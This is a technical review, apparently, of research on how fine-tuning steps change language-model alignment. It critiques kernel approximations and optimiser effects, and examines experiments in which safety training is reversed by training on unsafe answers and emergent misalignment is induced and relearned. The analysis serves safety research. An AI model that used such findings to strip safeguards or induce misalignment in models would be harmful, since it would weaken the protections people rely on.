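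The remaining differences were also substantial. Without the penalty, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on SST-2 was 0.54. If this is a per-sentence average in nats, it is not far below the 0.69 between a certain answer and an even guess on a yes-or-no question. The word "Explains" in the title seems too strong given a difference this large.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the kernel to predict performance before training. They computed it for 32 examples and took its *condition number*, roughly the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. With adapters in the same two layers, ranking four datasets from lowest to highest condition number also ranked them from lowest to highest loss. Such a match would occur by chance one time in 24. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, different choices of adapted matrices changed the condition number from 39 to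 4,167, but accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues say that only adapters of the same type and number are comparable. Even so, the condition number seems better at predicting which datasets are difficult than which training choices are good.

### Larger models and stable couplings

In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples per task and compared its accuracy with that of a kernel classifier built from the original model. The first column below averages their results for the model before fine-tuning.

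| Domain | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Kernel classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 72.5% | 77.3% | 71.6% |
| Law | 58.9% | 52.4% | 54.5% |
| Psychology | 78.8% | 85.1% | 88.4% |

The share of the improvement from fine-tuning that a kernel recovers, as in the linearisation test by Malladi and colleagues, is a better criterion than the share of the fine-tuned accuracy it reaches. Wang and colleagues use the second criterion and conclude that a fixed kernel approximates fine-tuning well, because the kernel classifier reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned accuracy in every domain. The original model also reached that threshold in every domain without any training. In finance, the kernel classifier was slightly less accurate than the original model, so it recovered none of the improvement.

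Wang and colleagues also measured the kernel's stability directly, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B learned a financial task with low-rank adapters. They treated the kernel at each time as one long list of numbers and calculated its cosine similarity with the original kernel. The similarity stayed above 0.99, although the size of the kernel changed. They prove that if the similarity is at least $1 - \epsilon$, training behaves like training with the original kernel at a varying speed, apart from an error of at most

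$$\eta \, \|K_0\| \, \|\gamma\| \, \frac{\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1 - \epsilon},$$

where $K_0$ is the original kernel and $\gamma$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the last factor is about 0.14. An error of 14% of $\eta \, \|K_0\| \, \|\gamma\|$ could easily exceed a weak influence between two particular examples.

A high cosine similarity doesn't even guarantee a stable ranking. Suppose half of the couplings are 1.07 and the other half are 0.93, and training swaps the values of the two groups. The ranking reverses, but the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels is still just above 0.99. This could happen if most of the kernel comes from features that all the examples share, such as the prompt format.

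Ren's experiment on handwritten digits provides better evidence for stable rankings, though from a much simpler network. The ranking of the couplings between digit classes changed little after the early epochs, even though the average norm of the kernel changed a lot. It is therefore reasonable to assume a stable ranking here, but clearly wrong to assume a fixed kernel. These couplings are averages over classes, so the couplings between individual pairs of images may have changed more.

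The linear account seems to hold better when the network is pretrained. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, found that the kernel changed more slowly during fine-tuning in a pretrained network than in a randomly initialised one. They measured the change from one step to the next, and small changes per step can still add up over a long run. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) credits Ren and Sutherland with validating the assumption of stable relative influence for language models.

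The measurements most relevant to safety, by Lu and colleagues, suggest that couplings can remain stable during ordinary safety training but change quickly if the training data or loss is designed to separate the prompts.

### How Adam changes the kernel

Adam gives every parameter its own step size. To see what this does, suppose first that these step sizes are fixed and put them in a diagonal matrix $P$. The parameter change is then $\Delta\theta = \eta P J_u^\top (p - \pi_u)$, so

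$$\Delta z_o = \eta \, K_P(o,u) \, (p - \pi_u) + O(\eta^2), \qquad K_P(o,u) = J_o P J_u^\top.$$

Each parameter's term in the kernel is now multiplied by $P_k$. Adam gives larger factors to parameters whose gradients are usually small, so those parameters contribute more to the kernel than they would under plain gradient descent. The rest of the theory still holds with $K_P$ in place of $K$: influence is symmetric, a small step can't raise the loss on its own training example, and the driving and rebound forces add up to the total.

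On Adam's first step, $P$ varies with the gradient. Adam divides an average of the gradients so far by the square root of an average of their squares. On the first step there is only one gradient $g$, so the result for each parameter is $g_k / |g_k|$, apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. Every parameter with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by about $\eta$, in a direction that depends only on the sign of its gradient.

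Adam can reverse the effect of a training step on another example. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient of the loss is $(1, 0.01)$ on the training example $u$ and $(0.1, -1)$ on another example $o$. If we take one step of plain gradient descent on $u$, the loss on $o$ falls by $0.09\eta$, because the inner product of the gradients is $0.1 - 0.01$. The first Adam step instead uses the signs $(1, 1)$, and the loss on $o$ rises by $0.9\eta$. If we train on $o$ instead, the signs are $(1, -1)$ and the loss on $u$ falls by $0.99\eta$, so under Adam the two examples have opposite effects on each other.

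The size of the residual also no longer affects the size of the step. If the whole gradient shrinks by a factor of 100, its signs stay the same, and so does the step. A first Adam step on a refusal that the model already gives 99% of the time can move the parameters as far as a step on one that it never gives. The step also can't be split into driving and rebound forces, because the sign of a sum generally differs from the sum of the signs.

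Malladi and colleagues use a sign-based kernel for early training with Adam. This kernel is the inner product of the gradient at the evaluation input and the signs of the gradient at the training input, so it isn't symmetric. In their prompted tasks, Adam and plain gradient descent reached accuracies within 4 points of each other, though similar final accuracy doesn't mean that individual steps had similar effects. They also cite Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel can describe Adam training in general when batches are large.

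For a single step later in a run, a fixed $P$ is usually a good approximation, because after 100 steps with Adam's common default settings, the current gradient has only about 1% of the weight in the average of squared gradients. But Adam also averages the gradients themselves, so only a tenth of the current gradient enters the current step, and most of an example's effect comes in the following steps. Comparing the model just before and just after one step therefore misses most of the current example's effect and includes the effects of earlier ones.

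### Adapters, batches and weight decay

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) leave each large weight matrix $W$ frozen and train an added product $BA$ of two much thinner matrices. Malladi and colleagues analyse the case where $B$ starts with random values and $A$ with zeros. The gradient of a logit with respect to $W$ is a sum of matrices $\delta x^\top$, one per token of text, where $x$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output. Training $W$ therefore adds terms of the form $(\delta_o \cdot \delta_u)(x_o \cdot x_u)$ to the kernel, and training $A$ changes them to

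$$(B^\top \delta_o \cdot B^\top \delta_u)(x_o \cdot x_u).$$

At the first step, $B$ has no gradient because $A$ is zero, so the adapter replaces each $\delta$ with a random projection onto $k$ numbers, where $k$ is the adapter's rank. Random projections approximately preserve inner products, and Malladi and colleagues use this to prove that the kernel hardly changes if $k$ is large enough.

Typical ranks are small, however. With $k = 8$ and suitable scaling, the projected inner product of two unit vectors at right angles has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.35. These errors partly average out over many tokens and layers. The projection should preserve strong couplings but may not preserve weak ones, which matters if emergent misalignment results from many weak couplings.

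Developers also often adapt only some matrices. If they leave out the output layer, the kernel loses the identity term $(h_o \cdot h_u) I$ that we derived for an untied output layer. The rest of the kernel has rank at most $D$, the size of the hidden state, which is usually far smaller than the vocabulary. A nonzero multiple of the identity matrix has full rank, so the kernel can no longer be the scalar kernel in the four-token examples, and a push on "Sorry" has to affect other tokens too.

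Mini-batches are simpler. In plain gradient descent with a batch of $n$ examples, the first-order effect is the average of the separate effects:

$$\Delta z_o = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{u=1}^{n} K(o,u) \, (p_u - \pi_u) + O(\eta^2).$$

Gradient clipping scales down the whole batch gradient when its norm exceeds a threshold, so one example with a very large gradient can weaken the effects of all the others. In an early Adam step, the examples' effects don't simply add up, because the update depends largely on the sign of each entry in the batch gradient, and one example can change that sign.

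Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and adds $-\eta\lambda J_o \theta$ to the logit change, where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the decay. This term is the same for every training example. It is also small: with $\eta = 0.00001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, weight decay shrinks the parameters by only about 0.1% over 1,000 steps. With adapters, it pulls $BA$ towards zero and hence the model towards its original state, so it is a real restoring force, unlike the rebound force.

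### Computing a prediction

We can predict the effect of a training example without computing the kernels themselves. For a 20-token training completion and a 30-token answer, there would be 600 kernels of 45 gigabytes each, or 27 terabytes in total. Instead, one backward pass computes $J_u^\top (p - \pi_u)$ for the whole completion. Forward-mode differentiation then multiplies the result by $J_o$, which gives the predicted changes in all logits at every position of the answer. This second step typically takes only a few times as much computation as running the model once on the answer.

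Approximations are more useful for comparing thousands of examples. Wang and colleagues sum all the logits for an input and take the gradient of the sum using only the adapter parameters, which make up about 0.5% of the full gradient for Llama-3-8B. They then project each gradient onto 8,192 random directions and take inner products. Computing the gradients takes six minutes per 1,000 examples on one A100 GPU, so 36,000 candidates take under four hours.

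The sum of all logits is an odd choice for a language model because the entries of a residual add up to zero, so training never pushes all logits up together. Wang and colleagues argue that the sum still works because the gradients of different tokens' logits are almost orthogonal, with similarities below 0.02. But each token has one coupling with itself and about 150,000 with other tokens. If all the couplings with other tokens had a similarity of 0.02, together they would outweigh the token's coupling with itself by about 3,000 to one. So for the sum to work, the similarities have to be small, and the positive and negative ones have to nearly cancel.

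The method did help with choosing training data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 68.7% over eight tasks after training on 1,000 examples from the target domain. Adding 9,000 randomly chosen general examples raised the average to 74.3%, and adding 9,000 chosen by the method instead raised it to 76.6%. Most of the gain came from having more data, and the rest came from the selection. This shows that the approximation is useful for ranking examples, but not that it can predict how much one of them will change a refusal rate.

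Malladi et al., Rahimi Afzal et al. and Wang et al. all tested complete training runs. None of them compared the predicted change after one step with the actual change in a large language model, although this would be the most direct test of the formula and would take fairly little compute. One could predict the logit changes as above, take the step with the developer's usual optimiser and learning rate, and compare the predicted and actual changes on harmful requests, harmless look-alikes and unrelated prompts. For a smooth network, the prediction is guaranteed to be accurate if the step is small enough. The test would show whether the steps developers take are that small.

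## From one step to a whole run: reversal and re-exposure experiments

A typical step changes $S$ too little for sampling to detect, so Huang and colleagues tested their account on whole training runs. They trained models towards one kind of answer, then towards the opposite kind, then back towards the first. They describe the results as "consistency evidence" because they measured neither the driving force nor the rebound force. The results match several qualitative predictions of the formula, but simpler explanations also predict some of the same results.

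### Three stages of training

Huang and colleagues used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They first trained each one briefly on Alpaca-cleaned, a set of ordinary instructions with answers, so that it could follow instructions. They left Qwen3-8B out of the safety experiments because its released checkpoints already include safety training. The three main settings were:

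| Setting | Stages 1 and 3 | Stage 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (BeaverTails) | safe answers written by Qwen3-8B | the dataset's own unsafe answers | share of answers to 1,000 prompts that ShieldGemma-9B accepts |
| Emergent misalignment | harmful or incorrect advice | correct, harmless advice | share of answers to 44 prompts that ShieldGemma-9B rates 4 or 5 out of 5 for misalignment |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | positive reviews, or negative ones | the opposite kind | share of continuations that a sentiment classifier labels positive |

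Each stage used 8,192 examples. Huang and colleagues updated all the parameters with AdamW and repeated each run with three random seeds, which changed the order and selection of the data. Their learning rates were very low, between $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so 1,024 steps at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ could move a parameter by only about 0.0005. Such small changes make a stable kernel more plausible than at higher learning rates, but they didn't measure the kernel in these runs.

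Huang and colleagues say the judge's error is known to be small, but independent tests of ShieldGemma-9B on BeaverTails answers are less reassuring. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports an F1 score of 63.6% and *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) one of 62.4%. (F1 combines the share of harmful answers that a judge flags with the share of flagged answers that are harmful.) *FanarGuard* (2025) gives 75% for a variant labelled "combined", and *ShieldGemma* (2024), by the judge's developers, reports that the judge beat GPT-4. None of these figures applies exactly, because Huang and colleagues wrote their own instructions for the judge.

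A judge with constant error rates would do little harm here. If it accepts 90% of safe answers and 40% of unsafe ones, a rise in $S$ from 0.5 to 0.9 is measured as a rise from 0.65 to 0.85. The curve is flatter, but a safer model still scores higher. Errors that depend on how the answers are written matter more, because two models with different refusal styles could then get the same score without being equally safe.

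### Why reversal is fast

In Stage 2, the models quickly lost the effects of safety training and returned to their original scores, however long Stage 1 had lasted. Misaligned models returned to normal just as readily when trained on good advice. Huang and colleagues conclude that aligned and misaligned states are both unstable, because the rebound force opposes training in Stage 1 and helps it in Stage 2.

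Under the formula, a step in the reverse direction can have a larger effect than another step forward. Suppose there is one aligned token and one non-aligned token, the kernel is the identity matrix and $S = 0.9$. The rebound force is −0.8 whichever token we train on. The driving force is +1 for the aligned token and −1 for the non-aligned token, so the totals are 0.2 and −1.8. The reverse step is therefore nine times as effective as another step forward.

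But the residuals explain this without inertia. The model already gives the aligned token a probability of 0.9, so the residual is only 0.1 for that token and 0.9 for the other. Any classifier trained with cross-entropy has the same asymmetry.

The same example explains why the length of Stage 1 matters so little. If $S$ starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is such that 128 steps on the aligned token raise it to 0.90, then 1,024 steps raise it only to 0.99, because the residual keeps shrinking. Returning $S$ to 0.5 takes about 39 reverse steps after the short run and 68 after the long one, so undoing eight times as much training takes less than twice as many steps.

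Kernel theories of forgetting reached a similar conclusion earlier. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, studied networks with a fixed kernel and a squared-error loss. They define forgetting as the squared change in the outputs on an old task $S$ after training on later tasks. For a single later task $k$, it is

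$$\left\| \, \Sigma_S \, (V_S^\top V_k) \, M_k \, \tilde{y}_k \, \right\|^2 .$$

Here $\tilde{y}_k$ is the residual on the new task before training, and $M_k$ converts it into a parameter change along the new task's directions. The overlap matrix $V_S^\top V_k$ measures how much the two tasks share directions, and $\Sigma_S$ measures how strongly the old outputs respond to a change along each direction. Forgetting is zero if the residual is zero, and large if both the residual and the overlap are large. Safe and unsafe answers to the same kind of prompt should overlap heavily, and a model that has just learned to refuse has a large residual on unsafe answers. So we would also expect fast reversal from this theory, without a separate rebound force.

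Answer length can also affect how quickly a model appears to realign. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with low-rank adapters, alternating between risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the misaligned model, and a second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

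Rao and colleagues tested only one model on eight questions, with 50 sampled answers to each, so their study doesn't overturn the results of Huang and colleagues, who found the same pattern in several models and settings. But it does suggest a control for the safety experiment, in which Qwen3-8B wrote the safe answers and the unsafe ones came from BeaverTails. The two sets probably differ in length and style as well as in safety, and matching them on length and style would show how much of the speed comes from the change in alignment itself.

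### Are narrow refusals easier to undo?

The prediction about narrowness is more specific. Huang and colleagues built four sets of refusals to prompts from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful instructions. The narrowest set used the same sentence for every prompt, and the next used the ten refusal sentences described earlier. The third contained refusals that Qwen3-8B wrote for each prompt, and the fourth contained the same refusals rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical.

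They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set, then reversed the training with either unsafe answers or Alpaca-cleaned. Among models with the same safety rate, those trained on narrower refusals lost their safety faster with both kinds of reversal data.

The formula can produce this difference. Suppose $S = 0.8$, the kernel is the identity, and we train on the only compliant token. If the model is narrow, with only one way to refuse, the refusal's logit falls by $0.8\eta$ and the compliant token's rises by $0.8\eta$, so the log-odds of refusing fall by $1.6\eta$. If the model has ten equally likely refusals, each refusal's logit falls by only $0.08\eta$, and the log-odds fall by $0.88\eta$. The log-odds of refusing therefore fall about 1.8 times as fast in the narrow model.

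The advantage of diversity depends on the kernel, though. If the ten refusals were coupled to each other as strongly as to themselves, every refusal's logit would fall by the full $0.8\eta$, and the two models would lose safety equally fast. Ten refusals that are nearly the same in the kernel might therefore give little protection. Huang and colleagues ranked their datasets by how they made them, so we don't know how different the refusals were in the kernel.

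The sets also differ in ways other than diversity. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is short, while a refusal that responds to the details of a request is probably longer and may offer a safe alternative. Length or content could therefore make the more diverse refusals last longer. A fairer test would use ten sentences of the same length and similar content in one set, and only one of them in the other.

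Another limitation is that the training data and the safety test both used the full set of HEx-PHI prompts. So the experiment measures how quickly a model stops refusing requests it has learned to refuse, but doesn't test whether diverse refusals also last longer on new requests.

Huang and colleagues also found that the narrower sets produced *lower* safety rates by the end of Stage 1, which they attribute to a stronger rebound force. In the simple case at $S = 0.8$, however, training the one-refusal model on its refusal raises the log-odds by $0.4\eta$, while training the ten-refusal model on an even mixture of its refusals raises them by only $0.22\eta$. A narrow posterior strengthens the rebound force, but it strengthens the driving force even more when the data match it. The two forces also could not balance permanently at a lower safety rate in this case, because training continues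 until the model reproduces the data, which contain only refusals. The lower rates need another explanation, such as poorer fit to the prompts or errors by the judge.

### What does unrelated data isolate?

Huang and colleagues used Alpaca-cleaned as reversal data to isolate the rebound force. That force depends on the model's predictions at the Alpaca prompts, so the argument holds only if the model has also started refusing ordinary requests.

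Such refusals could easily explain the result. Stage 1 trained the models only on refusals. A model that has learned to give the same sentence to every harmful prompt can do so without using the prompt's content, so it may give that sentence to harmless prompts too. Suppose it refuses 60% of Alpaca prompts, while a model trained on diverse refusals refuses 20%. In the two-token case, a step on an ordinary answer then pushes against refusal three times as hard in the first model. If harmful prompts are coupled equally strongly to Alpaca prompts in both models, the first model also loses its safety three times as fast.

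Measuring the refusal rate on Alpaca prompts at the start of Stage 2 would test this directly. Stage 1 could also include ordinary questions with helpful answers, so that none of the models learns to refuse everything.

The warm-up is another problem. All the models had already trained on Alpaca-cleaned before Stage 1, so returning to it in Stage 2 is itself a form of re-exposure. Under Huang and colleagues' own account of relearning, that earlier training should make the models adapt to the data faster.

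Training a model on answers it has just sampled itself to the Stage 1 prompts would be a cleaner test for a tendency to revert. The driving and rebound forces would then cancel on average, so the formula predicts no average change in $S$ to first order. If $S$ still drifted back towards its original value, something the first-order formula leaves out would have to be the cause.

### The elasticity account

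The term "rebound" comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which explains reversal differently. On its account, fine-tuned models tend to return to the distribution they learned in pretraining, because pretraining used far more data. The paper calls this *elasticity* and compares it to two springs in series, in which the weaker spring stretches more under the same force.

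Their theorem treats a language model as a compressor, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining data and the alignment data, after an adjustment that makes them comparable. Then

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left( k \, \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} \right),$$

where $k$ is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and $l$ is the amount of new data relative to the alignment data. The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". If the pretraining set is a million times larger, adding new data should harm compression of the alignment data on the order of a million times as fast.

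However, the theorem concerns a model that compresses all three datasets together, so it would give the same result if alignment came first and pretraining last. It therefore only weakly explains sequential fine-tuning, where each step depends on the current parameters. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

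Their first experiment compared moving forward in fine-tuning with moving back. They saved three checkpoints during one pass of supervised fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones, and the reverse. Going back gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. Some differences were large, such as 0.167 going back against 0.235 going forward, but others were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327.

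A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a model resists less. The loss on another model's answers is the entropy of those answers plus the KL divergence between the two models. If later checkpoints wrote more varied answers, those answers would be harder for any model to predict. Subtracting the entropy would remove this effect.

In the second, more relevant experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more positive data started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of the other models. The decline then slowed. The initial decline was faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

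The two-token example can't explain why the curves cross. In that example, the speed of reversal depends only on the current value of $S$. If the better model fell to the other model's score, both would follow the same path from then on, so the better model could never fall below the other. For the curves to cross, the models must differ in something besides $S$. This could be the narrowness of their answers, as Huang and colleagues' formula allows, or the kernel.

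The slowing of the decline doesn't distinguish between the accounts. Ji and colleagues interpret it as resistance to leaving the pretraining distribution, but a proportion also changes more slowly as it approaches zero, even if the log-odds keep falling steadily. Plotting the log-odds would help separate these explanations. On the elasticity account, the decline should slow near the original model's score, wherever that is, whereas the kernel formula has no term that makes the original score special.

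The reversal of emergent misalignment doesn't settle the question either. Training on good advice returned the misaligned models to their original behaviour, as elasticity predicts, but it also trained that behaviour directly.

### Equal scores can hide different models

Two models can have the same alignment score but different posteriors, and so respond very differently to the same training step.

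Suppose there are four tokens, of which $a_1$ and $a_2$ are aligned and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are not. The kernel is the identity, and we take one step on $a_1$.

| Probabilities of $a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2$ | $S$ | Driving force | Rebound force | Change in $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.09 | $0.178\eta$ |
| (0.1, 0.4, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.09 | $0.028\eta$ |

For the first model, $c = (0.8, 0.2, -0.5, -0.5)$ and the residual is $(0.6, -0.1, -0.25, -0.25)$. Their dot product is 0.71, and multiplying by $\pi^+\pi^- = 0.25$ gives 0.178. For the second model the dot product is only 0.11, because much of the probability the step adds to $a_1$ comes from $a_2$, which was also aligned. The same step is more than six times as effective in the first model, entirely because of the driving force.

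A step on $a_2$ would reverse the two results, and an even mixture of $a_1$ and $a_2$ would improve both models equally, so the first model isn't generally easier to align. A leftover preference helps only if it matches the new training data.

The difference is also much smaller over a whole run. With $\eta = 0.1$ and the same kernel throughout, the first model reaches $S = 0.7$ after about 14 steps on $a_1$ and the second after about 23. They reach 0.9 after about 62 and 67 steps, respectively. As the second model learns $a_1$, its steps become more effective, and it almost catches up.

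Two models with the same average score can also differ on individual prompts. Suppose one model refuses every harmful request with probability 0.5, and another refuses half the requests with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.01. Both have $S = 0.5$, but with the same contrast and logit shifts, a step would change the second model's score only about one twenty-fifth as much. Even models with the same probabilities can respond differently if their kernels differ.

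More generally, *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that, under standard regularity conditions, no amount of input-output testing can certify that a model will stay aligned after an update.

### Faster relearning

Huang and colleagues use hidden differences to predict what they call the *rehearsal priming effect*. Stage 1 makes some aligned answers more likely relative to others. Stage 2 may bring the overall score back down without removing this preference. When training returns to the Stage 1 data, the model should then learn faster than one with the same score but less earlier training.

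They relate this to forgetting in linear models, where training on a new task can leave part of an old solution untouched. For example, suppose an old task sets two parameters to $(1, 1)$, and a new task uses only the first and sets it to 0. The second parameter keeps its value, so a model that returns to the old task only has to relearn the first. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) analyses repeated training on such tasks and shows that, for certain orderings, even the worst-case forgetting shrinks to zero. Safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts are a harder case, because no model can reproduce both.

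To test the prediction, Huang and colleagues varied the length of Stage 1 and began Stage 3 from Stage 2 checkpoints whose scores matched the original model's. To find these checkpoints, they checked every 128 steps to locate the right part of the run, then checked every step there. The scores had to agree within 0.005 for safety and film reviews, and within 0.03 for misalignment. Models with a longer Stage 1 relearned faster in every setting.

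This is the paper's strongest evidence that training history matters. Comparing models at the same score rules out the obvious explanation that longer training only raised the starting score.

However, the match is less exact than the thresholds imply. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error can be as high as 0.016, about three times the tolerance of 0.005. Choosing the checkpoint with the closest measured score also tends to select one that matches partly by luck. Scoring the chosen checkpoints again on new samples would give a better estimate of how closely they match.

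For misalignment, the problem could be worse. The tolerance of 0.03 allows a difference of one answer out of 44. If the original model almost never gives misaligned answers, a checkpoint at 0.1% and another at 3% would both count as matched, although their log-odds differ by 3.4. The second would relearn much faster even if it had no hidden preference. Matching on log-odds would work better when scores are close to 0 or 1.

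Including a model that skips Stage 1 but goes through Stage 2 would also help. Models that had a longer Stage 1 probably needed more Stage 2 steps to return to the original score, so they also saw more of the prompts or film vocabulary that both stages share. That extra exposure could speed up relearning for reasons unrelated to alignment.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism might explain why models sometimes recover information after *unlearning* (training intended to remove it). Let $\mathcal{A}$ contain the answers that don't reveal the information. Unlearning can raise $S$ while leaving the non-aligned posterior intact, so later training on a related topic may bring the information back. They limit this explanation to information that the model learned in fine-tuning, because they don't expect the kernel to be stable during pretraining.

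### What the log-probabilities show

Huang and colleagues looked for the hidden difference more directly by measuring the probability that the matched Gemma-2-2B checkpoints assigned to the Stage 1 data. The table shows the average log-probability per token. The first column of numbers is for the base model, and the others are for models trained for the stated number of Stage 1 steps and then on enough of Stage 2 to restore the original score.

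| Stage 1 data | Base model | 128 steps | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews, seed 1 | −3.000 | −2.893 | −2.885 | −2.881 | −2.874 |
| Negative reviews, seed 1 | −3.038 | −2.921 | −2.915 | −2.910 | −2.903 |
| BeaverTails, seed 1 | −1.376 | −1.152 | −1.103 | −1.064 | −1.041 |
| Misalignment, seed 1 | −2.318 | −2.080 | −2.111 | −1.925 | −2.131 |
| Misalignment, seed 2 | −2.318 | −2.190 | −2.216 | −2.174 | −2.140 |
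| Misalignment, seed 3 | −2.342 | −2.222 | −2.237 | −2.200 | −2.159 |

These numbers are closely related to the aligned posterior. An aligned answer $y$ has probability $\pi(y \mid x) / S_x$ among aligned answers, where $S_x$ is the score on prompt $x$. If two models have the same $S_x$ and one gives $y$ a higher log-probability, its log-probability under the aligned posterior is higher by the same amount. The experiment matches only the average score over prompts, so this holds only approximately.

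The largest jump, 0.224 on BeaverTails, is between the base model and the model with 128 steps. The increase from 128 to 1,024 steps is 0.111. Huang and colleagues interpret the whole pattern as a lasting effect of Stage 1, but the base model went through neither Stage 1 nor Stage 2. Some of the first jump may therefore come from Stage 2, which also taught the models how answers in this dataset usually look.

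This is especially likely for the film reviews. Positive and negative reviews share most of their vocabulary and style, so training on negative reviews probably makes positive ones more predictable too. The first 128 steps account for 0.107 of the gain on positive reviews, and the next 896 steps add only 0.019. Measuring the log-probabilities after Stage 2 alone would show how much of the 0.107 comes from Stage 1.

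The increase from 128 to 1,024 steps is better evidence, because all of those models went through Stage 2. On BeaverTails, this increase was between 0.100 and 0.111 in all three seeds. A gain of 0.1 per token makes a 50-token answer about 150 times as likely. Longer Stage 2 training could still have contributed, since the models may have needed different numbers of steps to match the scores.

The misalignment results are much less regular. With the first seed, the log-probability rises to −1.925 after 512 steps and then falls to −2.131, which is lower than after 128 steps. With the other two seeds, it increases overall but dips at 256 steps. Matching scores on only 44 prompts may have produced some of this noise. All the misalignment checkpoints remain above the base model, but without the Stage 2 control, this isn't clear evidence that Stage 1 had a lasting effect.

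Other studies support the idea that forgotten behaviour can leave a trace. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) found that facts a model had once learned kept an advantage in relearning over control facts, even after a statistical adjustment for how well the model already performed on them. The paper claims only that the advantage survives adjustment for the behaviour it could measure. *Lost but not erased* (2026) swaps layers between speech models to find where in the network faster relearning of a forgotten language comes from. The same method could test where the effect of safety training remains.

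*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) suggests that such traces don't last forever. Its networks learned an artificial grammar, then trained on data without some of its rules. For a while, they could relearn most levels of these rules much faster than a new network could learn them, but they lost this advantage after long fine-tuning. The lowest level never showed the advantage, because a new network learned those rules within very few steps, while the fine-tuned network first had to undo their suppression. Huang and colleagues began Stage 3 as soon as the score had returned to its original value, when a trace would be easiest to find. They could extend Stage 2 well beyond that point and, for the film reviews, use a few positive examples to bring the score back to baseline before measuring how fast the model relearns.
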